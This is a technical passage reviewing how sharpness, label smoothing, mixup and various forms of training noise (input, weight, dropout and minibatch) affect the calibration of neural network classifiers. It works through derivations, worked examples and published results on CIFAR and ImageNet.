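*Too Sharp, Too Sure* by Morosini and colleagues connects margins to sharpness, or how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the second derivatives of the loss. Because calculating this eigenvalue repeatedly takes a lot of compute, they use a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on part of CIFAR-10.

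They compared five training methods. Gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon makes updates similar in size in all directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

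For each run, they calculated the correlation over time between ECE and sharpness. The table gives averages over four learning rates.

| Method | Correlation with training ECE | Correlation with test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The strong correlations on training data are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities start low, rise to a peak and fall again, and curves with that shape tend to correlate. On test data, the relationship disappears for AdamW and Muon. Muon's training ECE falls almost to zero while its test ECE stays high.

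Morosini and colleagues also tested whether low sharpness causes low ECE. SAM kept sharpness below that of ordinary training, yet its training ECE followed much the same path and peaked at a similar height. BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, had a much lower peak in training ECE, although its sharpness sometimes rose into the thousands. Low sharpness was therefore not necessary for low training ECE. They concluded that the course of training matters more than the flatness of the final solution.

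### What the margin theorems establish

The proposed link between calibration and sharpness is the robust margin, which is the smallest margin found anywhere within a fixed small distance of an input. Let Q be the average of e^−(robust margin), so that small or negative margins dominate it. For K classes and any set of data,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q, and sharpness ≤ 2C² × (K − 1) × Q,

where C limits how strongly the logits respond to small changes in the weights.

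The proof of the ECE bound starts with a single example, where the gap between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is at most 1 minus the probability of the true class. By the softmax formula, that is at most (K − 1) × e^−margin. Sorting predictions into bins cannot increase the average gap, and replacing the margin with the robust margin cannot lower the bound.

For the networks in question, however, the bound is uninformative. Every wrong answer has a margin of zero or less and adds at least 1 to the sum behind Q, so Q is at least the error rate. With ten classes, the bound is then at least nine times the error rate. It exceeds 1 once the error rate passes 11.1%, and ECE can't exceed 1 anyway. All the networks that Morosini and colleagues later used to test their remedy had test errors above 14%. Even at an error rate of 5%, the bound is at least 0.45, roughly ten times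 the ECE that researchers typically measure at that accuracy. With 100 classes, the bound exceeds 1 once the error rate passes about 1%. A shared upper bound also doesn't force ECE and sharpness to move together.

The other theorem applies when the network classifies every training example correctly. With Q now computed from ordinary margins on the training set,

Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q,

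and sharpness is at most 2C² × K × (K − 1) times the training ECE. This does tie the quantities together, though loosely: for ten classes, the lower and upper limits on ECE differ by a factor of 90.

At this stage, training accuracy is 100% in every bin, so training ECE equals 1 minus the average confidence and measures underconfidence. A fall from 0.03 to 0.001 means that average training confidence has risen from 0.97 to 0.999, through the same margin growth that makes a network overconfident on test data. A falling training ECE is therefore not evidence of good calibration, and an optimiser that lowers it quickly, as Muon does, may be making test calibration worse. Morosini and colleagues recognise this difference between training and test calibration, and propose that large margins are harmful when they are fragile, meaning that they collapse under small changes to the input.

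### A loss that targets robust margins

Their remedy, CalMO, adds two penalties to cross-entropy. The first compares the network's probabilities for an image with those for a slightly altered copy, chosen in three gradient steps to raise the loss as much as possible. The second is the squared gradient of the margin with respect to the input, which is large when small changes to the image move the margin a lot. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with each optimiser, without tuning the penalty weights. They also tried label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high probability.

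| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.029 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.089 |

CalMO helps most clearly with Muon. With SAM, its improvement of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between runs. Focal loss had a lower ECE than CalMO with SGD and AdamW, but with SAM, focal loss and label smoothing both did much worse. A method that lowers confidence can apparently overshoot when the network is already nearly calibrated, though ECE alone doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

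The improvements have different sources. If these networks were overconfident in every bin, average confidence under SGD rose from about 83% to 86% with CalMO, so higher accuracy explains the whole improvement. With Muon, average confidence fell by about 3 percentage points and accuracy rose by 1.4 points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence.

Training ECE was slightly higher with CalMO than with cross-entropy for all four optimisers (e.g. 0.008 against 0.003 for Muon). Since training accuracy was almost 100%, the networks trained with CalMO were a little less certain of their training labels, and they were better calibrated on test data. These results fit the basic account of margin growth better than they fit the idea that training and test calibration improve together.

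### Do flatter solutions calibrate better?

In the same experiment, replacing SGD with SAM under plain cross-entropy lowered ECE from 0.081 to 0.020, more than CalMO did with any optimiser. SAM is similar to weight noise, but it perturbs the weights in the direction that most increases the loss rather than in a random direction. Researchers disagree about whether it helps by finding flatter solutions.

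Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offer a different explanation. Let p be the probability of the true class at the current weights and q its value at the perturbed weights, where it is lower. They prove that

loss at the perturbed weights ≥ loss at the current weights − λH(p) + H(q),

where H is entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5, and λ = (1 − q)/(1 − p) is greater than 1. They interpret the term −λH(p) as a reward for keeping p away from 1.

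The inequality doesn't support such a strong claim. Minimising a quantity need not minimise a lower bound on it, and this bound is very loose. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, the loss at the perturbed weights is 0.105 while the bound is −0.02, which is uninformative because cross-entropy loss is never negative. The two entropy terms sum to at most zero, so the inequality is weaker than the fact that the perturbation raises the loss.

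Their experiments are more persuasive. On ImageNet, they trained networks from scratch with and without SAM.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 77.0% | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.3% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.4% | 0.097 | 0.037 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.4% | 0.018 | 0.017 |

For the ResNet, accuracy hardly changed and most of SAM's advantage disappeared after temperature scaling, so SAM mainly lowered confidence. For the transformer, SAM raised accuracy by 4 points and lowered average confidence by about as much (again assuming overconfidence in every bin), and a quarter of its advantage in ECE remained after temperature scaling. SAM's perturbation also has to be the right size. When Tan and colleagues increased it on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the predictions kept rising, but ECE fell and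 then rose.

None of this requires the final solution to be flat, and other evidence suggests that it often isn't. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, found that better-calibrated models typically had sharper minima than their baselines, across several kinds of model and dataset. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, repeated the comparison with tighter controls. They trained ResNets, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and transformers from ten starting points each, and for each starting point every method used the same initial weights and data order. Networks trained with weight decay, altered images or SAM often reached sharper minima than the plain baselines, and were also more accurate and better calibrated.

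Their explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned. In a demonstration with two rings of points, moving the rings closer together made the trained networks sharper, although every network classified all the test points correctly.

Confidence offers a simpler explanation for the link between sharpness and calibration. The Gauss-Newton matrix contains a factor that, for two classes, equals p(1 − p). This is 0.048 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.003 at 0.997. A network that is almost certain of every training label can therefore appear flat just because its probabilities are so close to 1. Morosini and colleagues describe the extreme case in linear models, where the second derivatives of the loss go to zero while the classifier becomes arbitrarily confident. Mason-Williams and colleagues used different measures, but these also depend on derivatives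 of the loss, which shrink as training probabilities approach 1. Weight decay and altered images keep those probabilities lower, so they could make a network look sharper and also improve its calibration. If so, finding that weight noise leads to flatter solutions would not by itself be evidence that it improves calibration.

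## Theory: what noise does to the training objective

Under plain cross-entropy, margins keep growing even after a network classifies every training example correctly. With noise, training minimises the average of the loss over all possible noise values instead of the loss on the original training examples. Calculating this average shows whether the logits that minimise it are finite for a given kind of noise, and what confidence they produce. The average does not include the separate effect of randomness in individual training steps.

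### Random labels and label smoothing

Suppose that at every training step the program replaces each label, with probability a, by a class drawn at random from all K classes. The draw sometimes returns the true class, so with K = 10 and a = 0.1 the label is wrong 9% of the time.

For a target that gives probability q_k to class k, cross-entropy is

loss = −sum over k of q_k × log p_k.

Cross-entropy loss is linear in the target, so the average loss over random targets equals the loss for the average target. Here the average target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others, the same target that label smoothing uses. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing as the average effect of randomly replacing labels.

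The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target. The best gap between the true class's logit and each other logit is therefore

ln((K(1 − a) + a)/a),

which is 4.51 for K = 10 and a = 0.1. Confidence at this optimum is 0.91. With 1,000 classes and the same a, the gap is about 9.1, in agreement with the calculation in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). As a approaches 0, the best gap becomes infinite.

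*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rewrites the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a/K times the sum of these gaps, which makes it easier to see why the optimum is finite. In the ten-class example, if all the wrong classes have equal logits, cross-entropy falls by about 0.31 per unit of gap when the gap is 3, but by only about 0.022 per unit when it is 6. The added term rises by 0.09 per unit at every gap, so the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 4.51, where the two rates are equal.

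### What the strength of smoothing controls

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) studies a broad family of penalties on logits, including label smoothing, mainly in linear two-class models. In these models, the direction of the weight vector determines the predicted class, and the vector's length affects only the confidence.

With a penalty of this kind, training pushes the logits of all examples toward a tight cluster around one finite value. Beck and colleagues proved that for normally distributed data, the best direction is always Fisher's linear discriminant, whatever the form or strength of the penalty. This is a classical classifier calculated from the class means and the spread of the data. The best length depends on the penalty's strength.

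They also simulated data with heavier tails, using a penalty on the squared logit. Introducing the penalty changed the direction abruptly, but strengthening it changed mainly the length. So in this setting, adding some smoothing can change accuracy, but adding more mostly rescales the logits, much as temperature scaling does. The initial change can be valuable, as in an idealised case where the informative feature has no noise of its own. There, the penalty halved the number of training examples needed, from two per input feature to one.

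Label smoothing also lowers confidence that was already correct. Suppose a network has enough data to learn that 95% of the images of a certain kind show cats. Plain cross-entropy leads it to output 0.95. With label smoothing, K = 10 and a = 0.1, the best output is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.865. This probability is correct for the randomly altered labels but 0.085 too low for the real ones.

### Fresh flips and fixed errors

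The equivalence with label smoothing depends on drawing new labels at each step. Over 200 epochs with a = 0.1, an image in the ten-class example gets its true label about 182 times and each wrong label about twice. A network that is nearly certain of one label therefore has a large loss whenever a different one is drawn.

If the program draws the labels once and keeps them, 9% of the images have the same wrong label in all 200 epochs. A flexible network can memorise those labels, just as it can memorise the fixed errors in CIFAR-10N.

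Even fresh flips match label smoothing only on average. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. At the optimum of the ten-class example, label smoothing gives a gradient of zero. With random flips, the gradient for the true class's logit is −0.09 in 91% of draws and +0.91 in the other 9%, so the weights keep moving.

This movement may affect accuracy. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) trained small networks with both methods and found that random flips improved accuracy, while the equivalent soft labels barely changed it.

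Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, offer one explanation. Their main theorem concerns regression with squared error, starting near a solution with almost no training loss. If the program adds fresh noise of variance s² to the labels, SGD moves towards a stationary point of

training loss + (learning rate × s²/batch size) × R.

For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix, so the extra term penalises sharpness. The noise makes the weights fluctuate around the solution. These fluctuations raise the loss more where it is steeply curved, and over many steps the weights drift towards flatter regions. Damian and colleagues extend the result to classification.

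The theorem shows that two methods with the same average loss can produce different networks, but a drift towards flatness isn't in itself evidence of better calibration.

### Small noise in the inputs

Now suppose that the program adds independent random values with mean zero and variance s² to the coordinates of each input. If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the average loss. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

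average noisy loss ≈ loss + (s²/2) × sum over i of ∂²loss/∂x_i².

For a two-class network with logit z, probability p = σ(z) and label t (1 or 0), the chain rule splits each second derivative into two parts:

∂²loss/∂x_i² = p(1 − p) × (∂z/∂x_i)² + (p − t) × ∂²z/∂x_i².

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that the second part can be dropped for small noise if the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough to output the average label at each input. The errors p − t then average out. The remaining penalty is

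(s²/2) × p(1 − p) × (squared length of the gradient of z with respect to the input).

The penalty that input noise adds to the training objective is large where a small change to the input would change the logit a lot. Training with noise therefore favours smooth functions, which are less able to fit individual examples.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to Gaussian noise added to the input and to the activations of every hidden layer. Each layer contributes a similar penalty, based on how sensitive the logits are to that layer's activations. In randomly initialised six-layer networks, the second-order penalty was larger than all the higher-order terms combined for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps.

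Their theoretical case for better calibration is indirect. Smoother functions score lower on certain measures of model complexity, and Guo and colleagues had observed that less complex networks tend to be better calibrated. This argument is about overfitting and doesn't establish how confident the network will be.

The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1, so the approximate penalty can disappear where overconfidence is worst.

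### An exact example with Gaussian input noise

A model with one weight can be solved without the approximation. The training set has one example of class 1 at x = 1 and one of class 0 at x = −1, and the model gives class 1 the probability σ(wx). Without noise, the loss on each example is log(1 + e^−w), so the best w is infinite.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the inputs of each class form a bell curve around 1 or −1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 at a noisy input x are

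((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/(2s²) = 2x/s².

The true probability is therefore σ(2x/s²), which has the same form as the model. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the best weight is w = 2/s².

At s = 1 the best weight is 2, and the confidence at the original training points is 0.88. At s = 0.5 the best weight is 8, and the confidence is 0.9997. Halving the noise multiplies the logit by four, so a modest change in noise can raise the model's confidence from well below 1 to almost 1.

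The second-order formula does not reproduce this optimum, because the loss it gives keeps falling as w grows. At s = 1 and w = 2, it gives an average loss of 0.337, fairly close to the exact value of 0.356. At s = 1 and w = 10, it gives 0.002, while the exact value is 0.87.

Occasionally, a noise value is large enough to carry a point across the boundary between the classes, where a large weight produces a very high loss. This limits w, and an expansion around the original point can't capture it. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, likewise found that the second-order formula underestimates the true penalty for very confident predictions.

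The trained model is perfectly calibrated for the blurred training data. Its calibration on real data depends on how widely the real inputs vary. Suppose the real inputs are normally distributed around 1 for one class and around −1 for the other. The table shows the model's average confidence on these inputs.

| Noise in training | Real standard deviation 0.5 (accuracy 97.7%) | Real standard deviation 1 (accuracy 84.1%) |
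|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.958 |
| s = 1 | 0.849 | 0.841 |

Confidence matches accuracy only when the noise has the same spread as the real data. Too little noise leaves the model overconfident by about 12 percentage points, and too much makes it underconfident by about 13. The boundary between the classes stays at x = 0 in every case, so the noise has no effect on accuracy here.

Noise can also duplicate variation that the training set already contains. If the model learns from a very large sample of real inputs with standard deviation 1, the right weight is 2. Adding noise with s = 1 doubles the variance and reduces the best weight to 1, so the confidence at x = 1 falls from a correct 0.88 to 0.73. Input noise helps calibration when it approximates variation that a small training set lacks. Random pixel noise doesn't much resemble the differences between photographs of cats, whereas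 crops and mirror images come somewhat closer.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, had already described this blurring, in which training on noisy inputs replaces the clean target with its average over the noise. They also calculated the average output of a fixed network when its inputs are noisy. The network has one hidden layer and a linear output, and its hidden units use the cumulative normal curve, which is close in shape to a sigmoid.

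In this network, averaging over Gaussian input noise has the same effect as dividing the input to each hidden unit by √(1 + s²‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the unit's weight vector. Units with large weights lose the most steepness. This resembles temperature scaling, but the divisor differs from unit to unit and applies inside the network. The exact result doesn't extend to networks with more layers.

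It also gives an example in which averaging over noisy copies at test time softens a network's output without changing its weights.

### When noise keeps the logits finite

The one-weight example suggests a general condition for two-class problems. Let M be the margin of a training example after the noise has acted, and suppose that multiplying the last layer's weights by c turns M into cM. The loss is then log(1 + e^−cM).

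If M is positive for every possible noise value, the average loss tends to zero as c grows, and noise does not stop the margins from growing. If M is sometimes negative, the loss in those cases is at least c × |M|. The average loss then eventually rises with c, so the c that minimizes it is finite. Noise therefore limits the logits if its effect grows with the weights and is sometimes large enough to reverse the sign of the margin.

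Gaussian noise added just before the last layer meets this condition, since it has no maximum size. In a deep network, however, training can also enlarge the activations that receive the noise. If the noise doesn't grow with them, reversals become rarer and the margins can keep growing. Noise scaled in proportion to the activations avoids this problem.

### Dropout

Dropout noise is proportional to the activations, but it doesn't always reverse a margin. Suppose two features both equal 1 and both have weight c. With a dropout rate of one half, dropout doubles the features it keeps so that their average stays the same. The margin is then 4c in a quarter of draws, 2c in half of them and 0 in the remaining quarter. It is never negative, so the average loss keeps falling towards (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, as c grows.

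If the weights are instead 3c and −c, the clean margin is 2c, but dropping only the first feature makes it −2c, so the best c is finite. Dropout limits the logits when a correct answer depends on some features outweighing others, but not when all the features agree.

*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) contains a related proof that, for linear models, the dropout penalty stays bounded as any one weight goes to infinity while the others stay fixed. The usual penalty on squared weights grows without limit in this case.

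Wager and colleagues analysed dropout on the input features of logistic regression and related models. The average noisy loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that doesn't depend on the labels. For a dropout rate d, the second-order approximation to this penalty is

½ × d/(1 − d) × sum over examples i and features j of p_i(1 − p_i) × x_ij² × w_j².

A weight therefore adds to the penalty only on examples where its feature is present, and adds little where the prediction is confident. This favours rare but informative features. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples that had active useful features, compared with 66% for a penalty on squared weights.

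The gain comes from better use of the features, which is a reduction in overfitting. The formula has two opposing effects on confidence. It discourages large weights, but for given weights it is smallest when predictions are confident. The formula does not tie confidence to accuracy.

*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the dropout penalty in these networks can be negative, depends on the labels, and often doesn't increase monotonically with the dropout rate. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates the change in the average loss from a second effect, which comes from the randomness of the updates. Random label flips have the same two effects.

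### Fixed noise in the weights

Suppose training adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation s to each weight of a linear two-class model. The margin then has standard deviation s‖x‖ regardless of the size of the weights, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. This noise can change the sign of a small margin, but the chance of that becomes negligible as the margin grows.

For a large margin m, the average loss is approximately

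e^−m × e^(s²‖x‖²/2).

If s‖x‖ = 1, the noise multiplies the loss by 1.65, as if the margin were 0.5 smaller. A larger margin still lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. The noise can even increase the margin, because the margin must be 0.5 larger to reach the same loss.

Larger weights can also weaken the effect of fixed-size weight noise in deep networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by c changes the sign of a margin only when dividing the noise by c would. Fixed-size noise therefore has to be combined with something that limits weight growth, such as weight decay. Noise proportional to each weight can limit the logits of a linear model by itself, because its effect grows with the weights.

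### Variational learning as label smoothing

Variational learning fits a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. It minimises the average loss under this distribution plus a penalty for departing from a chosen starting distribution, the prior. If the fitted distribution is Gaussian, averaging the loss over it amounts to training with weight noise.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, proved that this has the same effect as changing each example's label. For logistic regression with noise of fixed size, let f be the logit at the average weights and f̃ the logit at randomly perturbed weights. Each gradient step is identical to an ordinary step in which the label y becomes y + e, where

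e = σ(f) − E[σ(f̃)]

and E denotes the average over the noise.

The proof starts from the ordinary gradient, which is the feature vector times σ(f) − y. Averaging the loss over the noise replaces σ(f) with E[σ(f̃)], so the second factor becomes E[σ(f̃)] − y, which equals σ(f) − (y + e).

The size of e depends on how strongly the sigmoid curves near f. If f̃ has a variance of 1, e is zero at f = 0, about 0.039 at f = 1.5 and about 0.004 at f = 5. At f = 0, upward and downward changes in probability cancel. At f = 5, the sigmoid is so flat that the noise hardly changes the probability. Between these values, the curve bends, so a fall in the logit changes the probability more than an equal rise does. The adjustment is therefore largest for examples near, but not on, the class boundary.

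Unusual features can add to the effect by increasing the variance of f̃. When Yang and colleagues applied the variational algorithm IVON to handwritten digits, the largest adjustments went to atypical digits. The formula is approximate for neural networks because the weight noise also changes the features the network computes.

Noise softens the labels of misclassified examples only, as label smoothing would, and the sign of e gives correctly classified examples a stronger push towards large margins. At f = 2 with a noise variance of 1, σ(f) is 0.881 and its average over the noise is 0.845, so e is 0.036. If the true label is 0, the example is misclassified and its target softens from 0 to 0.036. If the true label is 1, the target becomes 1.036, which is higher than any probability.

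The second part of the objective keeps the weights finite. In the logistic-regression theorem, it equals half the squared length of the average weight vector, which is ordinary weight decay.

The sign also means that, in this two-class model, predicting with the average weights gives higher confidence than averaging the probabilities of many noisy copies. A benefit measured with averaged probabilities may therefore disappear when the finished model uses only the average weights.

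### Minibatch noise

SGD is noisy even when nobody adds noise, because each step uses a random batch of examples. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, summarise the strength of this noise as

noise scale = learning rate × number of training examples/batch size.

With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 125, the noise scale is 40. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, divides the noise scale by 1 minus the momentum coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.9 raises it from 40 to 400.

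The formula describes training well only when the learning rate is small enough. It also doesn't apply to networks with batch normalisation, where each example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch. For networks without batch normalisation, Park and colleagues found that the best noise scale, adjusted for the size of the initial weights, is proportional to network width. They chose the best scale by test accuracy, so the best scale for calibration may differ.

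Mandt and colleagues proposed in 2017 that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate Bayesian sampling. In Bayesian inference, the data and a prior define a posterior, a distribution over plausible weights. Averaging predictions over the posterior lowers confidence where those weights give different predictions. If SGD's fluctuations around a minimum resembled samples from the posterior, minibatch noise would provide some of this benefit without extra computation.

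*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to doubt the resemblance. If the training loss is exactly zero, every example's gradient is zero, so the minibatch noise vanishes and the weights stop moving. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but its gradients shrink as the network assigns its training labels probabilities closer to 1. Minibatch noise therefore fades as overconfidence develops, while fresh label noise does not.

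The fluctuations can also differ in shape from the Bayesian posterior. For linear regression with noisy labels, a small learning rate and large batches, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD's fluctuations are about equally wide in every direction. With a broad prior, the posterior for the same problem is wide in directions where the data contain little information and narrow in the others. No choice of learning rate or batch size can make the two match unless the data are equally informative in all directions.

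Most training runs also end with a low learning rate and keep one set of weights. Even if SGD did sample from the posterior, a single sample would not provide the reduction in confidence that comes from averaging predictions over many samples.

### Why the right strength depends on the error rate

None of these objectives contains the quantity that calibration requires, which is the rate of correct answers on new data. Label smoothing sets a target confidence in advance. If a ten-class network reached the same average confidence on test images as its smoothed target, it would match its accuracy at

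a = (10/9) × test error rate.

The formula gives 0.056 for a network with 5% errors and 0.28 for one with 25% errors. The common choice of 0.1 would make the first network underconfident and leave the second overconfident. The formula is only a rough guide, because test confidence doesn't usually equal the target exactly. Still, every method depends in the same way on something outside the training loss. Input noise needs to match the real spread of the data, and weight noise needs to be suitably balanced with weight decay.

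Two networks can fit their training labels equally well and still have test error rates of 5% and 25%, so practitioners can't determine the right noise strength from the training loss. They have to choose it using held-out data, as with temperature scaling. Even then, a single strength may match confidence to accuracy only on average, leaving the network underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones.

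## Experiments with noise in labels and blended examples

Label smoothing and mixup both train a network on target probabilities below 100%, so the logits that minimize the loss are finite. Researchers have tested them mostly on image classifiers. Softer targets usually lowered confidence, as the theory predicts, but they lowered expected calibration error (ECE) mainly in networks that were already clearly overconfident.

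### Confidence penalties and label smoothing

An early method left the labels alone and penalised confident outputs instead. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, trained networks on

loss = cross-entropy − β × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the network's probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, this loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds the others by 1/(βp), where p is the confidence. The best confidence is 0.9996 for ten classes and β = 0.1, but only 0.28 for 100 classes and β = 1. A safe-looking change in β can therefore have a very large effect.

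Pereyra and colleagues tested label smoothing and a confidence penalty as ways to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a 40-layer DenseNet with dropout had an error rate of 7.04%. Adding label smoothing reduced it to 6.89%, and adding the confidence penalty instead reduced it to 6.77%. On handwritten digits, a network trained with dropout gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while label smoothing and the confidence penalty both spread the probabilities out. Pereyra and colleagues did not report ECE, so their experiments show that the methods lowered confidence but not whether they improved calibration.

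In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured how label smoothing affects calibration. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing of 0.05 lowered the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet from 0.150 to 0.024. On ImageNet, smoothing of 0.1 lowered the ECE of Inception-v4, a convolutional network, from 0.071 to 0.035. The ImageNet network's accuracy was 80.9% with and without smoothing, so the improvement came from changes in its confidence, not from fewer errors. Temperature scaling of the unsmoothed networks gave slightly lower ECEs, 0.021 on CIFAR-100 and 0.022 on ImageNet.

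### What smoothing erases

Müller and colleagues also examined how label smoothing changes the activations in a network's last hidden layer. The output layer holds one weight vector, or template, per class, and an image's logit for a class is high when its activations lie close to that class's template. Label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target, so training pushes each image's activations to be equally far from every wrong template. In plots of the activations, images of each class formed tighter clusters with smoothing than with ordinary training.

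The tight clusters lose information about how much an individual image resembles other classes. To measure this loss, Müller and colleagues took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the difference between the two classes' logits carried about which image the network had received. Late in training with label smoothing, the difference carried little information beyond the image's class.

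This loss matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes part of this interpretation because smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which can make those classes easier to distinguish. The network can also give new images different confidences even when the training images form tight clusters. Müller and colleagues found that clusters of CIFAR-100 validation images spread out towards the centre and covered the full range of confidences.

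### Mixup

Mixup softens the labels by an amount that depends on the input. For two training images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the network receives

image = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and target = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The program draws the mixing proportion λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α makes most blends resemble one of the two images, while α = 1 makes all proportions equally likely. The larger share averages 0.84 at α = 0.4 and 0.75 at α = 1.

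Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested mixup on several image datasets. The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
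| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 (CIFAR-10) or 1 (CIFAR-100) | 95.6% | 0.046 | 78.5% | 0.6 |

With the smaller α, mixup slightly improved both accuracy and ECE. With α = 1, accuracy was almost the same, but ECE was several times higher on CIFAR-10. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to underconfidence. Across their experiments, ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, while overconfidence kept falling as α increased.

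Label smoothing also made the network underconfident on CIFAR-10. Its ECE of 0.089 is about twice the error rate of 4.5%, and overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate. A target of about 0.9 is too low for a network that is right 95.5% of the time. The confidence penalty's unusually high ECE of 0.6 on CIFAR-100 is plausible at β = 1, where the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.28 and the network is right 78.5% of the time.

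Mixup also improved the calibration of a 50-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNeXt on ImageNet. It beat label smoothing on the ResNeXt but not on the ResNet. Its accuracy was about 0.4 percentage points higher than the other methods'.

### Mixing the images without the labels

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, so either change could have improved calibration. Blending images is a form of data augmentation, so the network rarely sees the same blend twice and has less chance to memorise. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as before but gave each blend the full label of whichever image had the larger share, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog was labelled 100% cat.

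Across several datasets and networks, blending images but keeping hard labels did not give the calibration benefit of full mixup. The softened labels therefore account for much of that benefit. A flexible network can learn which image dominates a blend, so its margins can still keep growing when the labels are hard. Soft labels prevent this by penalizing overconfidence. For a blend of 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" with soft labels, assigning 0.99 to "cat" and 0.01 to "dog" gives a loss of 1.39, while the lowest possible loss is 0.61.

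The experiment leaves open whether blending the images contributes to calibration, because the hard-label version also teaches the network to switch abruptly from certainty about one class to certainty about another as a blend passes 50:50, which ordinary augmentation does not do. Blending may also help soft labels keep working over long training. In runs of 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training loss fell to zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it, and ECE with mixup showed no upward trend.

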